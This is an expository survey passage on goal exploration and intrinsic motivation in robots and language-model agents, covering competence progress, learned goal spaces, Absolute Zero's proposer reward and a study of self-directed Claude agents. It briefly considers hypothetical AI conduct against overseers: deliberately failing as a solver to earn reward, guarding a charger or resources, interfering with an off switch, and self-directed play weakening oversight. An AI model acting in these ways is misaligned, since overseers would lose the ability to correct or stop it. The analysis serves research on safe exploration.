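SAGG-RIAC is one case of a general procedure that Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, set out. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) later published an enlarged version under the same title, with more experiments. A robot that follows the procedure makes one short attempt after another, and each attempt goes through the same steps:

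1. The robot observes the context c, which is the situation before it moves, such as where the ball lies.
2. The goal policy, which is the program's rule for sampling goals, picks a goal g.
3. The exploration policy picks θ, the numbers that define a movement, by estimating which movement would best achieve g from c.
4. The robot carries out the movement and records everything it did and sensed along the way.
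5. The program condenses this record into an outcome o, such as the ball's final position.
6. It computes the score R(g, c, θ, o), which shows how well the outcome achieves the chosen goal. With the same function, it can score the outcome for any other goal.
7. It computes an intrinsic reward for having chosen g, which in these experiments is competence progress.
8. It updates the exploration policy with c, θ and o.
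9. It updates the goal policy with the intrinsic reward.
10. It stores the whole attempt for later use.

In the simplest case, the score is the negative distance between goal and outcome. Suppose the goal is to get the ball to (80, 60), in centimetres from a corner of the table, and the ball stops at (50, 20). That is 50 cm away, so the score is −50. To compute progress, the program finds the earlier attempt with the most similar goal and context, and scores that attempt's outcome against the present goal. If the earlier outcome was 70 cm from the present goal, the progress is −50 − (−70) = 20.

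The same push scores −5 for the goal (53, 24), which the arm wasn't trying to achieve. If the best earlier score for that goal was −30, the robot has become much better at it by accident. When it later samples a goal near (53, 24), it can start from this push. The robot can reuse the push because the scoring function is part of its own program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives only the reward for the task it was doing, and usually can't tell what reward the same movement would have received in another task.

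A goal doesn't have to be a position. Forestier and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot that pushes a ball in a walled room, with goals scored by

R = α·exp(−‖d_g − d₁‖²) + β·d₂ + (1 − α − β)·exp(−d₃²)

where d_g is the desired displacement of the ball, d₁ is its actual displacement, d₂ is the smallest distance the robot kept from the walls, and d₃ is the energy it used. A goal consists of values for d_g, α and β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, the robot should move the ball as specified while saving energy, and it doesn't matter how close it gets to the walls. With α = 0 and β = 1, it only has to stay away from the walls. By sampling these values, a robot samples a whole reward function. The designer has still chosen what the function can measure, and where goal spaces come from is a separate problem.

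The ten steps make up an exploration loop, and a second loop runs alongside it. Exploration needs a policy that can learn from each attempt immediately, even if it is imprecise. Forestier and colleagues use a memory of past attempts. Given a goal, the program finds the past movement whose context and outcome are closest to the present context and goal, and varies it slightly at random. The second loop can train a more accurate policy, such as a deep neural network, on all the stored attempts, for use on any goals someone later requests. In their experiments, Forestier and colleagues used the same lookup for this second policy, without the random variation.

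When there are several objects, each has its own goal space. Otherwise a single goal would have to specify every object at once, such as one toy on the left and another on the right, which may be impossible. The program first chooses an object and then a random goal for it, so it needs only one progress estimate per object. In the 2022 version, the robot makes one in five attempts without random variation, and the program updates its progress estimates only from these attempts so that the variation doesn't distort them. Forestier and colleagues use the name Active Model Babbling for the version that chooses objects based on progress.

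### An arm, two joysticks and a ball

Forestier and colleagues tested the procedure on a physical humanoid torso with one working arm. The arm had four joints, and each joint's movement depended on eight numbers, so a movement of the whole arm depended on 32. Each attempt lasted five seconds, and then the arm returned to its rest position.

The arm could reach two joysticks. The left one controlled nothing, and the right one turned and extended a second, smaller robot called Ergo, which could hit a tennis ball in a sloping arena. If the ball rolled fast enough, a ring of lights came on, and their brightness depended on the ball's speed. If the ball touched the edge of the arena, it triggered a sound whose pitch depended on the ball's position. To make a sound, the arm had to move the right joystick so that Ergo hit the ball to the edge. The program had no information about these connections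 and didn't mark any object as a tool.

The program also tracked eight objects that the arm could not affect. Two of them moved at random. The other six stayed still: the robot's disabled right hand, a camera, the arena, a lamp, and a toy and a button that were out of reach. With the arm's hand, the joysticks, Ergo, the ball, the light and the sound, this made 15 goal spaces. Each goal was an entire path or sequence of values over the five seconds, and 310 numbers described the outcome of each attempt.

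The experiment compared five ways of exploring:

- With random movements, the robot set no goals.
- With a single goal space, it always set goals for the ball, as an engineer might who only wanted it to move the ball.
- With a hand-made curriculum, it spent a seventh of its attempts on each of the seven controllable objects, in the order hand, left joystick, right joystick, Ergo, ball, light, sound.
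- With random choice, it picked any of the 15 objects with equal probability.
- With progress-based choice, it picked objects mainly by competence progress.

Forestier and colleagues ran random movements once and each of the other conditions three times, for 5,000 attempts per run. Random movements covered a wide range of hand positions but little else. The robot that only set goals for the ball did no better than random movements on any object. It had no record of a movement that affected the ball, so it had nothing to improve on. The hand-made curriculum worked in some runs and failed in others, depending on whether the robot discovered the next object before its time on the current one ran out. Only the robots that chose their goals at random or by learning progress discovered the light and the sound. Both did similarly well, and three runs of each were too few to show whether one was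 better.

Forestier, Portelas and colleagues repeated the experiment with six copies of the setup, 20,000 attempts per run and a simpler arm movement described by only 20 numbers. They did 23 runs with progress-based choice, 16 with random choice, 12 with the hand-made curriculum, six with random movements and six with ball goals only. The table gives the median percentage of positions or values that each object reached, measured on a fine grid that included many impossible ones.

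| Object | Random movements | Ball goals only | Hand-made curriculum | Random choice | Progress-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 24 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 23 |
| Left joystick | 4.7 | 3.3 | 26 | 18 | 22 |
| Right joystick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| Ergo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

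With more runs, progress-based choice was significantly better than random choice for both joysticks, the ball, the light and the sound, but the size of the advantage varied a good deal. The median run with progress-based choice put the ball in about 110 of the 10,000 cells in the ball's grid, against 100 with random choice. For the sound, the medians were 28 different pitches and 11. Progress-based choice also beat the hand-made curriculum for the right joystick and the sound, even though the engineer who designed that curriculum knew how everything worked.

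In a sixth condition, with one goal space covering all the objects, the robot learned to do little more than move its hand. It also chose its goals at random and varied its movements more crudely, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the separate goal spaces.

### How tool use emerged

In the runs where the robot chose what to practise based on its learning progress, it first made progress on moving its own hand. In most runs it next made progress on the left joystick, which was easier to reach, and then on the right one. It discovered Ergo and the ball while practising with the joysticks, and in some runs it went on to discover the light and the sound.

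The order arose because practice with one object made the robot more likely to move the next. Forestier and colleagues counted how often an attempt aimed at one object moved another. A random arm movement shifted the left joystick in 2.9% of attempts, and almost never moved anything further along the chain. Attempts to move the left joystick in a particular way hit the right joystick 3.3% of the time, and attempts on the right joystick moved Ergo 23% of the time. Practice with the left joystick, which controlled nothing, therefore led the robot to the right joystick, which controlled Ergo. A robot that practised only what looked useful could easily have missed the right joystick.

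Once the robot had discovered Ergo, it touched the right joystick, the more influential of the two, more often than the left, even though its reward had no term for influence. This isn't control-seeking, since the robot needed that joystick for goals involving other objects. Forestier and colleagues didn't test whether the robot also preferred to keep the joystick within reach when its goal didn't require it, and such a preference had little chance to appear because the arm returned to rest after each attempt.

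The robot's interest in its own hand hardly declined. Each goal for the hand was a whole path through the air, and there were so many learnable paths that the robot was still making progress on them when the experiment ended. In simulated versions where the goals were final positions, the agent lost interest in the hand once it had mastered them. A robot driven by progress may therefore practise with its own body for a long time without needing anything more from its surroundings, though how long depends on how the designer defines goals.

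### Where random goals do nearly as well

Choosing goals at random is surprisingly effective. Forestier and colleagues explain this by comparing it with novelty search, an evolutionary method that keeps and varies the most unusual behaviours. If the robot has so far pushed the ball only to places near the centre of the table, most random goals lie outside that area. The closest past outcome is then usually at the edge of that area, so the robot varies the push that sent the ball furthest in that direction. This way, the robot steadily learns to push the ball further out without measuring its progress.

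A robot that chooses goals at random can't avoid hopeless ones. Forestier and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional world in which an arm could pick up sticks and use them to move toys. When the arm could affect every object, it explored about equally well with random and progress-based choice. They then added ten objects that it couldn't affect, eight static and two moving randomly. Random choice became much less efficient, while progress-based choice showed no significant decline.

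The joystick experiment fits this pattern. The arm could not control eight of the 15 objects, so a robot choosing at random made 53% of its attempts on them. A robot choosing by progress picked at random only a fifth of the time, so it would make about 11% of its attempts on those eight objects if its measured progress on them were always zero. That alone would give it nearly twice as many attempts on objects it could move.

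The program gave zero weight to any object with no positive progress, and weighted each of the others by the exponential of its share of the total progress. As long as no object showed negative progress, these weights lay between 1 and about 2.7, so an object with rapid progress was at most about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with very little. Progress therefore served mainly to rule objects out, and the exact ranking of the rest probably mattered less, though Forestier and colleagues don't discuss this.

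How a robot practised could affect its learning more than which goals it chose. When Forestier and colleagues' simulated arm with the sticks varied a past movement, it repeated the movement unchanged up to the moment when the target object had begun to move, and varied only the rest. An arm that had once grasped a stick would therefore grasp it again and try something new with it. By the end of training, the arm moved the stick in 95% of its attempts with this method, compared with 7% when it varied the whole movement. In the median run, the tip of the stick reached 62% of the grid cells, compared with 13% when the whole movement was varied. Choosing goals at random instead of by learning progress lowered the 62% only to 37%.

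In a third test, set in the video game Minecraft, the agent had ten seconds to cross an arena, pick up a pickaxe, break through blocks and push a cart along a track. Random behaviour never moved the cart in 800,000 tries, and agents that set goals only for the cart never brought it to any of the requested places. Agents with progress-based choice brought the cart close to the requested place in a median of 11% of tests, and those with random choice in 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. For the pickaxe, the figures were 45% and 40%, a statistically significant difference. Agents with a hand-made curriculum explored more than those with progress-based choice but weren't significantly better at reaching requested goals.

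These experiments and the SAGG-RIAC results suggest that progress-based choice is most useful when many goals are impossible but the robot still encounters the possible ones often enough to measure some progress. Random choice works almost as well when nearly all goals are achievable, and the program has no progress to follow when almost none are.

### CURIOUS and the return to forgotten goals

A robot that relies on a memory of past movements learns quickly but generalises poorly. Each stored movement is a fixed solution to one situation. Forestier and colleagues expect their agents to struggle when starting situations vary widely and each allows only a few of the goals. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, can produce a single policy that adapts its actions as the situation changes.

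*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) applied the goal exploration loop to such a network. Its algorithm, also called CURIOUS, uses a single policy for several kinds of goals. The network builds on an earlier design, the universal value function approximator, which takes the current state and a description of the goal as input. It estimates how much reward the agent can expect from that state when pursuing that goal, and the agent learns which actions lead to more reward.

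Here the program reuses outcomes in a slightly different way. It keeps past attempts in a memory called a replay buffer and trains the network on them repeatedly. If an attempt to get the ball to the far corner leaves it in the middle of the table, the program can replay the attempt as if the middle had been the goal. The network then receives a reward for success and learns how to get the ball there. This technique, called hindsight learning, matters most early in training, when the agent almost never achieves the goal it has set.

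A robot that stores individual movements in memory can practise other things without losing a push it has already learned, whereas training a shared network on other skills can erase it. CURIOUS therefore selects goals by absolute learning progress, which counts losses of competence as well as gains.

In a robotic environment built for these experiments, Colas and colleagues found that agents focused on increasingly complex goals one after another, and returned to goals they were forgetting. They also report that the method coped with distracting goals and with changes in the robot's body. A damaged joint lowers competence, as forgetting does. Baranes and Oudeyer had already used absolute progress in SAGG-RIAC for this reason, so that a robot that breaks a part would return to familiar goals and check what it can still do. The joystick robot's rule, by contrast, gave no weight to objects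 with negative progress, so the robot would have returned to them only through random choices.

The network needs far more practice than the memory. According to Forestier and colleagues, deep reinforcement learning agents such as CURIOUS train for millions of steps, compared with 20,000 attempts for the joystick robot.

### How far ahead the robot looks

Several features of these designs limit what a robot can gain from planning ahead, which affects whether it has any use for lasting control over its surroundings.

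Attempts in these experiments are short. The joystick robot had five seconds and the Minecraft agent ten, and SAGG-RIAC ended an attempt when it reached a set limit. The designers did this because many goals were impossible and because returning to a standard posture made movements easier to learn. Each attempt is scored only on what happens before it ends, so a movement that left the ball in a handy place for the next attempt would earn nothing extra in the current one. Resets also limit the effect of mistakes. In the Minecraft arena, an agent that fell into a water hole could not get out, but it lost only the rest of its ten seconds. However, the ball and Ergo stayed where they were between the joystick robot's attempts, so one attempt could still affect the next.

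Goal choice usually involves no planning. Most of these programs use bandit selection, choosing the next goal by its recent reward alone. The joystick robot's program kept a running average of progress for each object and used it to choose. The robot practised the left joystick because it was getting better at moving it. This led to the right joystick and then to the ball, but the program hadn't planned that sequence. The 2022 version chose the object without considering the current context, so it couldn't prefer a goal because the last attempt had left things conveniently placed. Bandit selection isn't necessary, however. The goal exploration process allows for a goal policy that plans several goals ahead, and Schmidhuber's 1991 controller was already maximising a discounted sum of future progress.

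The reward for progress usually affects only the choice of goals, as in MAGELLAN. In the general procedure, the goal policy learns from the intrinsic reward, while the exploration policy learns from the movement and its outcome. If progress also rewarded the robot's movements, the robot could earn more reward by failing on purpose at first and then improving. Progress has slightly more influence in CURIOUS, where it also affects which attempts fill the replay buffer and so what the network learns from, but the network still learns to succeed at the goal.

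## Where the goals come from and who can steer them

A robot can use learning progress to rank its goals, but not to create them. The joystick robot practised making lights and sounds because Forestier and colleagues had written goal spaces for light and sound. Without those spaces, it would not have practised either, however fast it might have improved. Whoever supplies the goals therefore has a lot of influence over what a robot learns, and researchers have tried getting goals from several sources other than engineers.

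### Goal spaces that engineers write

Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018) point out in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* that goal exploration programs had until then relied on an engineer to describe the possible goals and define success. If the engineer describes each goal as a pair of coordinates for a ball, for example, the program can generate as many goals as it needs, and people can read them.

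When an engineer defines the goal space, it leaves out whatever they didn't think of. The arm might discover by accident how to make the ball spin, but with only two coordinates the program couldn't record the spin as an achievement or set it as a goal. If the engineer makes the space very broad, most goals in it are impossible to reach, which is why SAGG-RIAC failed in its largest goal spaces. A narrow space does make a robot easier to steer, since the robot can only choose goals that the space includes.

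### Goal spaces learned by watching

Péré and colleagues wanted a robot to learn its goal space from raw images. In the first stage, the learner observes pictures of an object in many positions, without acting. An algorithm learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in a "latent space". The program also estimates how often the pictures fall in each part of this space, so that it can sample goals that resemble what really happens.

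In the second stage, the program picks a point in the latent space as a goal, the arm makes a movement, and the program compresses a picture of the result into another point. The closer that point is to the goal, the better the arm did. The method then follows the goal-practice loop, though in these experiments the program picked goals at random and didn't use learning progress.

Péré and colleagues tried this with a simulated arm that could move and rotate an object. They measured how evenly the outcomes were spread over everything physically possible. With some compression methods, including a neural network called a variational autoencoder, the arm explored about as well as it did with a goal space designed by an engineer. Giving the latent space more dimensions than necessary did no harm, but a more elaborate autoencoder made exploration less efficient. The measure captures the variety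 of outcomes, so it doesn't directly show whether the arm could produce a particular outcome on request.

The latent space stays fixed once the arm starts to move, which Péré and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If the arm later encounters a toy that was in none of the pictures, it may have no sensible way to represent a goal involving that toy. People still influence the goals by choosing the pictures, but less precisely. An engineer can remove the left half of the table from a space of coordinates, whereas a number in a latent space may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

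### Asking a language model what is interesting

A robot can make steady progress on tasks nobody cares about. A robot arm could keep learning to place a ball one centimetre further left, and a program that chooses tasks by learning progress would not favour stacking blocks instead. *OMNI* (2023) describes this as a central difficulty for open-ended learning, which aims to build agents that keep acquiring new skills indefinitely. The tasks have to be interesting as well as learnable, and "interesting" is hard to define, let alone measure. OMNI therefore uses a foundation model, a large model trained on human-generated data, to judge which learnable tasks people would find interesting.

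In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the model also writes the tasks, along with the code for the environments in which an agent attempts them. As a second check, the program finds the archived tasks most similar to each new one, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them, for instance because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. The check is necessary because the model can't read the whole archive while it writes, and because models are often better at judging a proposal than at producing a good one.

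This filter compares one task with others, so a task can pass it and still teach a particular agent nothing useful. MAGELLAN also relies on a language model for information about what goals mean, but it corrects its estimates using the agent's own successes and failures.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that if a definition requires an agent's output to be novel and learnable, an agent could satisfy it forever without becoming more capable. Suppose a machine has eight buttons, and each gives a fixed reward whose decimals never end. Pressing a button gives an agent unlimited information, but the agent never needs more than three bits to specify the best button. They propose measuring the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and calling an environment open-ended only if this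 minimum can keep growing in proportion to time. Their proofs cover only bandit problems, in which a choice doesn't affect the situation the agent faces next, so they don't yet provide a test for robots.

### Goals matched to the learner's ability

A learner can also generate goals that suit its own current ability. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, does this with a method called ULEE, which trains two policies. The main policy is the one that he wants to end up with, and the goal-search policy looks for things it would find hard. In each new environment, training goes as follows:

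1. The goal-search policy explores for a few episodes, and the program turns some of the states it visits into candidate goals.
2. A neural network predicts how difficult each candidate would be for the main policy.
3. The program picks at random among the candidates whose predicted difficulty lies between a lower and an upper limit. If there are none, it picks from all the candidates.
4. The main policy gets a series of episodes, called a lifetime, in which to achieve the goal. The outcome is used to train both the main policy and the difficulty predictor.

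The goal-search policy gets more reward for visiting states that the predictor predicts will be difficult, so it learns to head for them. ULEE has already reached every candidate goal, so it avoids most of the impossible goals that a program can select when sampling from a large space.

Earlier methods usually rated a goal by how well the agent did at it immediately. Pappalardo rates it by how well the agent does after some time to adapt:

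difficulty = 1 − (share of the last K episodes in which the agent achieves the goal)

Suppose a lifetime has five episodes and K is 2. If the agent fails three times and then succeeds twice, the goal's difficulty is zero despite the early failures. Measuring difficulty this way pushes training towards goals that the agent can't work out in a few tries. It also suits the main policy, which isn't given a description of the goal and has to use its record of earlier episodes to discover what earns a reward.

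Pappalardo tested ULEE in small grid worlds with four or six rooms, where the agent saw only a five-by-five patch at a time. He reports that it explored and adapted better than the alternatives, which included other ways of choosing goals, training from scratch, and DIAYN, which trains an agent to acquire many distinguishable behaviours. He also reports that this advantage carried over to new objectives, rules and maps, and that ULEE's policy was a better starting point for longer training.

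The engineer still shapes the goals, however. Pappalardo had to decide which features of a state make up a goal. By default, a goal specified how many objects of each kind the grid should contain, and in an alternative version it specified the exact layout. He describes this choice as a bias about which behaviours are worth mastering. The goal generator could also see the whole state of the world during training, which a physical robot's program usually can't.

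### Absolute Zero and the reward for learnable tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models by having one model both set and solve problems. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three: the output from the program and input, a suitable input from the program and output, or the program from examples and a description. Running the code in Python checks both the problems and the answers, so no human has to check them.

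The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt the problem several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed,

proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer therefore gets no reward for problems that the solver always or never gets right. Between those extremes, the reward is higher for harder problems. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times.

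Zhao and colleagues say that the proposer gets the most reward for problems of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts per problem, the average reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. The formula seems to favour the hardest solvable problems, but the proposer gets nothing if all eight attempts fail, as they usually will when the solver's true success rate is 5%. More attempts would lower the 26% figure.

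Zhao and colleagues present the reward as a measure of how much the model would improve by practising a problem, but its formula uses only the present success rate. Learning progress compares success rates at two times, so the reward and learning progress can differ sharply, as these invented cases show.

| Problem | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Absolute learning progress | Proposer's reward |
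|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered long ago | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered just now | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Improving | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Stuck | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The proposer gets the most reward for the problem on which the solver is stuck. This is the noisy-television problem, because a task that depends on luck can stay at a middling success rate forever. ULEE can have the same problem if the stuck goal falls within its limits. Zhao and colleagues partly guard against it by running every proposed program twice and rejecting those whose outputs differ. A program that returned a fair coin toss would still pass that check half the time. A program that always gave the same answer, either "even" or "odd", would also pass, and if it was too complicated for the solver to follow, the solver could still sometimes guess correctly.

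Still, the present success rate has a practical advantage because the proposer keeps writing new problems, which have no earlier success rate to compare with.

Unlike progress in MAGELLAN, the proposer's reward also trains the model that chooses the goals. That model would get more reward as a proposer if it sometimes failed as a solver. However, the training method scores each response only by the reward for its own role, so a deliberately wrong answer would only lose reward.

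Zhao and colleagues trained existing language models further without using any problems written by people, apart from one trivial example program. Their main model had 7 billion parameters and had already received extra training on code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model at the time, which was trained on 57,000 curated examples. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on code. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. But Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family of models, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on curated problems.

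"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since the original models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text. Comparisons with other models test the whole system, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the proposer's reward and how much from plentiful practice with reliable marking.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model occasionally produced "concerning chains of thought" during this training. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and said it showed the need for safety-aware training. The observation shows that a model can produce worrying reasoning even when it practises only on automatically marked programming puzzles, but not that the learnability reward was the cause. The original model, or the same model trained on curated problems, might have produced similar text, and occasional examples give no rate to compare. Worrying reasoning also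 doesn't show that the model would act on it. Nobody could attribute the reasoning to the reward without counting such passages before and after training, and again with a different reward for the proposer.

### Capable agents with nothing to do

In all these methods, a program computes a reward or applies a filter. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used neither. They connected Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent, which they named Eko, received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. It had no task, and the model's weights didn't change. Every hour the program restored the island and cleared the agent's working context, but the agent kept the notes it had written to files.

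Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there. They climbed hills, built towers, laid out pictures with the cubes, bowled with the rock, and ran experiments on the island's physics. They all started in the same situation, but their histories diverged. Eight agents reached the highest point, and another spent most of its time arranging the cubes into figures such as an anchor and a sailboat. Some agents paused for long stretches. Cloos and colleagues argue that the behaviour meets several classical criteria for play, including self-imposed rules and make-believe, but they leave open whether the agents experience anything.

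Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything useful by giving each one an hour to work on set tasks and comparing them with 13 agents new to the island. One task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two, but throwing the rock hard creates more cubes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. The two groups did about equally well on another task, building a single tall tower.

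The agents kept what they learned in their notes. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files, the agent built an average of two towers instead of six, and its results on the other tasks didn't change. Notes could also limit what an agent did. The agent that made pictures had recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform. Eko had no equivalent of IAC's random actions to make it try jumping again.

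Eko's prompt described it as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, but this description does not seem to explain the range of its activities. Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without the description and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in that range. Agents based on two other models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, did far fewer kinds of things even with the full description, but they also ran in different coding software, so the model may not be the only reason. In every version, the agents were also influenced by the software, which told them to continue whenever they stopped.

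Cloos and colleagues didn't identify what inside the model produces this behaviour. The model received no reward during the run, but its earlier training could still have supplied the goals. Bowling, constellations and sailboats clearly come from human culture. In that respect the study resembles OMNI, except that here the model directly selects the activities, based on what it has learned to rate as interesting.

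The agents had little occasion to seek control on the island. Nobody competed with them for the cubes, and no person intervened during a run, so the study couldn't measure whether an agent would have stopped when told to. Cloos and colleagues warn that self-directed activity could conflict with following instructions and weaken oversight. They recommend developing play alongside existing safety methods, with additional monitoring and containment, in settings where exploration is safe, such as their own sandboxed and fully recorded island.

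### Steering by demonstration

People can use demonstrations to steer a robot that chooses its own goals. Nguyen and colleagues write that a teacher could give feedback, set up a new starting situation, show the robot how to achieve a goal it has already chosen, or show it a result worth aiming for. They chose to demonstrate a movement together with its result, which gives the robot both a new goal and a way to achieve it.

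They tested this on a simulated arm with a fishing rod, whose goals were places for the hook to land. After every 150 movements, or about 33 times over 5,000 movements, a simulated teacher showed the arm how to reach a place it hadn't yet reached. The program stored the demonstration as if it were the arm's own experience, had the arm repeat the movement several times with small variations, and then went back to choosing goals by competence progress.

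The combination was more accurate than practising alone or copying demonstrations alone. It also led the arm to explore an area of water that it had completely missed when practising alone, because very few movements sent the hook there. However, the demonstrations were recordings of the same simulated arm, so the learner had the unrealistic advantage of being able to copy them exactly. A person's arm moves differently, and Nguyen and colleagues hadn't yet tried human teachers.

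A demonstration steers the robot gently. It can draw the robot's attention to a goal, but the robot keeps practising that goal only while its competence at it is changing. A teacher also can't use a demonstration to tell the robot to leave something alone.

### Purposes

How much steering a robot needs depends on what it is for. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, describes intrinsic motivation as a way to acquire knowledge and skills that become useful later, when a user wants something done. He therefore suggests testing it in two phases. The robot first explores with no assigned goals, then has to carry out tasks it didn't know about in advance. Its performance on those tasks shows how useful the exploration was.

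*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) argues that almost anything a robot learns may turn out to be useful in a laboratory with three objects on a table, but not in a home or workshop, where there is practically no limit to what it could learn. There, the robot might spend its time on skills that nobody needs, or explore where it shouldn't. For example, it might search a personal bag, break fragile objects while handling them, or enter a forbidden room.

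One proposal is that a robot's learning should serve a "purpose", meaning what its designer or user wants from it. The robot would hold an internal version of the purpose, called a desire, and form goals to satisfy it in each new place. If the purpose is to have fruit sorted into containers, the goal might be bananas in a basket in one kitchen and apples in a pot in another. Some desires would be built in, and the robot would learn others from its users. A purpose could also rule things out, such as hurting people or breaking objects.

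Most of the difficulty is in linking these levels. The desire has to match what the person meant, and the robot has to work out which goals would satisfy it in an unfamiliar place and how to choose between conflicting desires. Baldassarre and colleagues mention keeping the battery sufficiently charged as one built-in desire. Unlike learning progress, such a desire could directly reward a robot for guarding its charger, so adding purposes to a curious robot could also add reasons to hold on to resources. Baldassarre and colleagues formalise the framework and list these problems, but they place the general problem of aligning AI with human values outside the paper's scope.

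In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) tested one part of the proposal. A user tells a simulated arm something like "learn to manipulate blue objects". A language model picks the relevant objects from a list of what the camera can see, and the arm starts each period of exploration near one of them. Its reward has three equal parts: the novelty of what happens, keeping the gripper within 15 cm of a relevant object, and lifting such an object at least 5 cm.

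Cartoni and colleagues compared this robot with two that explored without a purpose. It did better at reaching, pushing and moving the cubes its purpose covered, and it learned to put them in boxes, which the other two didn't begin to learn. It did somewhat worse with cubes outside its purpose. The experiment used only three training runs for each purpose and no physical robot. The starting position and the rewards for approaching and lifting also changed together, so the experiment can't show which helped most. The curiosity reward was for novelty, so the result may not apply to robots driven by competence progress.

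The experiment tested whether a purpose can attract a robot to useful objects. It had no forbidden objects or rooms, so this work has not yet tested whether a purpose can reliably keep a robot away from something. Even a perfect filter on goals might not be enough. If an engineer excluded the goal of disabling an off switch, the robot might still interfere with the switch while pursuing a permitted goal. The broken objects in Baldassarre and colleagues' own example are a milder case, since a robot can break a glass while pursuing the acceptable goal of moving it.

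## What rewards for covering new states do to behaviour

Cartoni and colleagues' robot arm earned part of its reward for novelty, whether or not it was getting better at anything. Rewarding novelty is one way to encourage an agent to cover more states. An agent can't cover many states once it is stuck, broken or switched off, so coverage rewards could lead to control-seeking. Whether they do depends on the formula, particularly on whether the reward for a state fades as the agent keeps returning to it.

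### Bonuses that fade

The simplest coverage reward counts visits. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, including the present visit, it receives a bonus of

r(s) = 1/√n(s)

or, in a steeper version, 1/n(s). RIDE divides by the same square root, so here too the hundredth visit to a place earns a tenth as much as the first.

Counting doesn't work for a robot with a camera, because it almost never sees exactly the same picture twice. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replaced the count with a prediction problem. One neural network, with fixed random settings, turns each picture into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict that list from the pictures the agent has seen so far. Its error is larger on unfamiliar pictures, so it can serve as a novelty bonus. The correct list depends only on the present picture,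 so it doesn't matter whether the next picture is random. A television with 1,024 pictures would attract the agent only until the second network had learned them all.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fading of this bonus as a serious drawback for designers who want exploration to continue, since the second network eventually adapts so well that the signal disappears. The fading also means that an agent that has been everywhere has little future bonus to lose.

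### An objective that doesn't fade

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, score a whole policy by how evenly it spreads the agent's time. They first compute the share of time that the policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the sum runs over all steps. The objective is the entropy of these shares:

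H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. If a ball spends equal time in ten places on a table, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. With two places it is 1 bit, and if the ball never moves, it is zero.

This formula doesn't depend on what the agent has done before. The far corner is worth no less after a thousand visits, and a policy that spreads the ball evenly over ten places scores 3.32 bits however long the arm has been following it.

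Entropy isn't a sum of fixed rewards for single steps, so ordinary reinforcement learning can't maximise it directly. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates how often the current collection of policies visits each state, trains a new policy with high rewards for rarely visited states, and adds that policy to the collection. At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy at random and follows it for the whole run. The reward within a round resembles a novelty bonus, but the algorithm's target, maximum entropy, stays the same across rounds.

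### When the ball falls off the table

The two kinds of reward can lead to different behaviour when there is a state the agent can't leave. Suppose the arm can move the ball among ten places on the table, or knock it onto the floor, where it stays for good. Only the ball's position counts as the state, and γ is 0.99. This example isn't in any of these papers, but the numbers follow from the formulas.

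If the arm keeps the ball on the table and spreads its positions evenly, the entropy is 3.32 bits. If the ball falls after ten steps, the floor gets 90% of the probability and the entropy drops to 0.77 bits. Maximising entropy therefore strongly favours keeping the ball from falling early.

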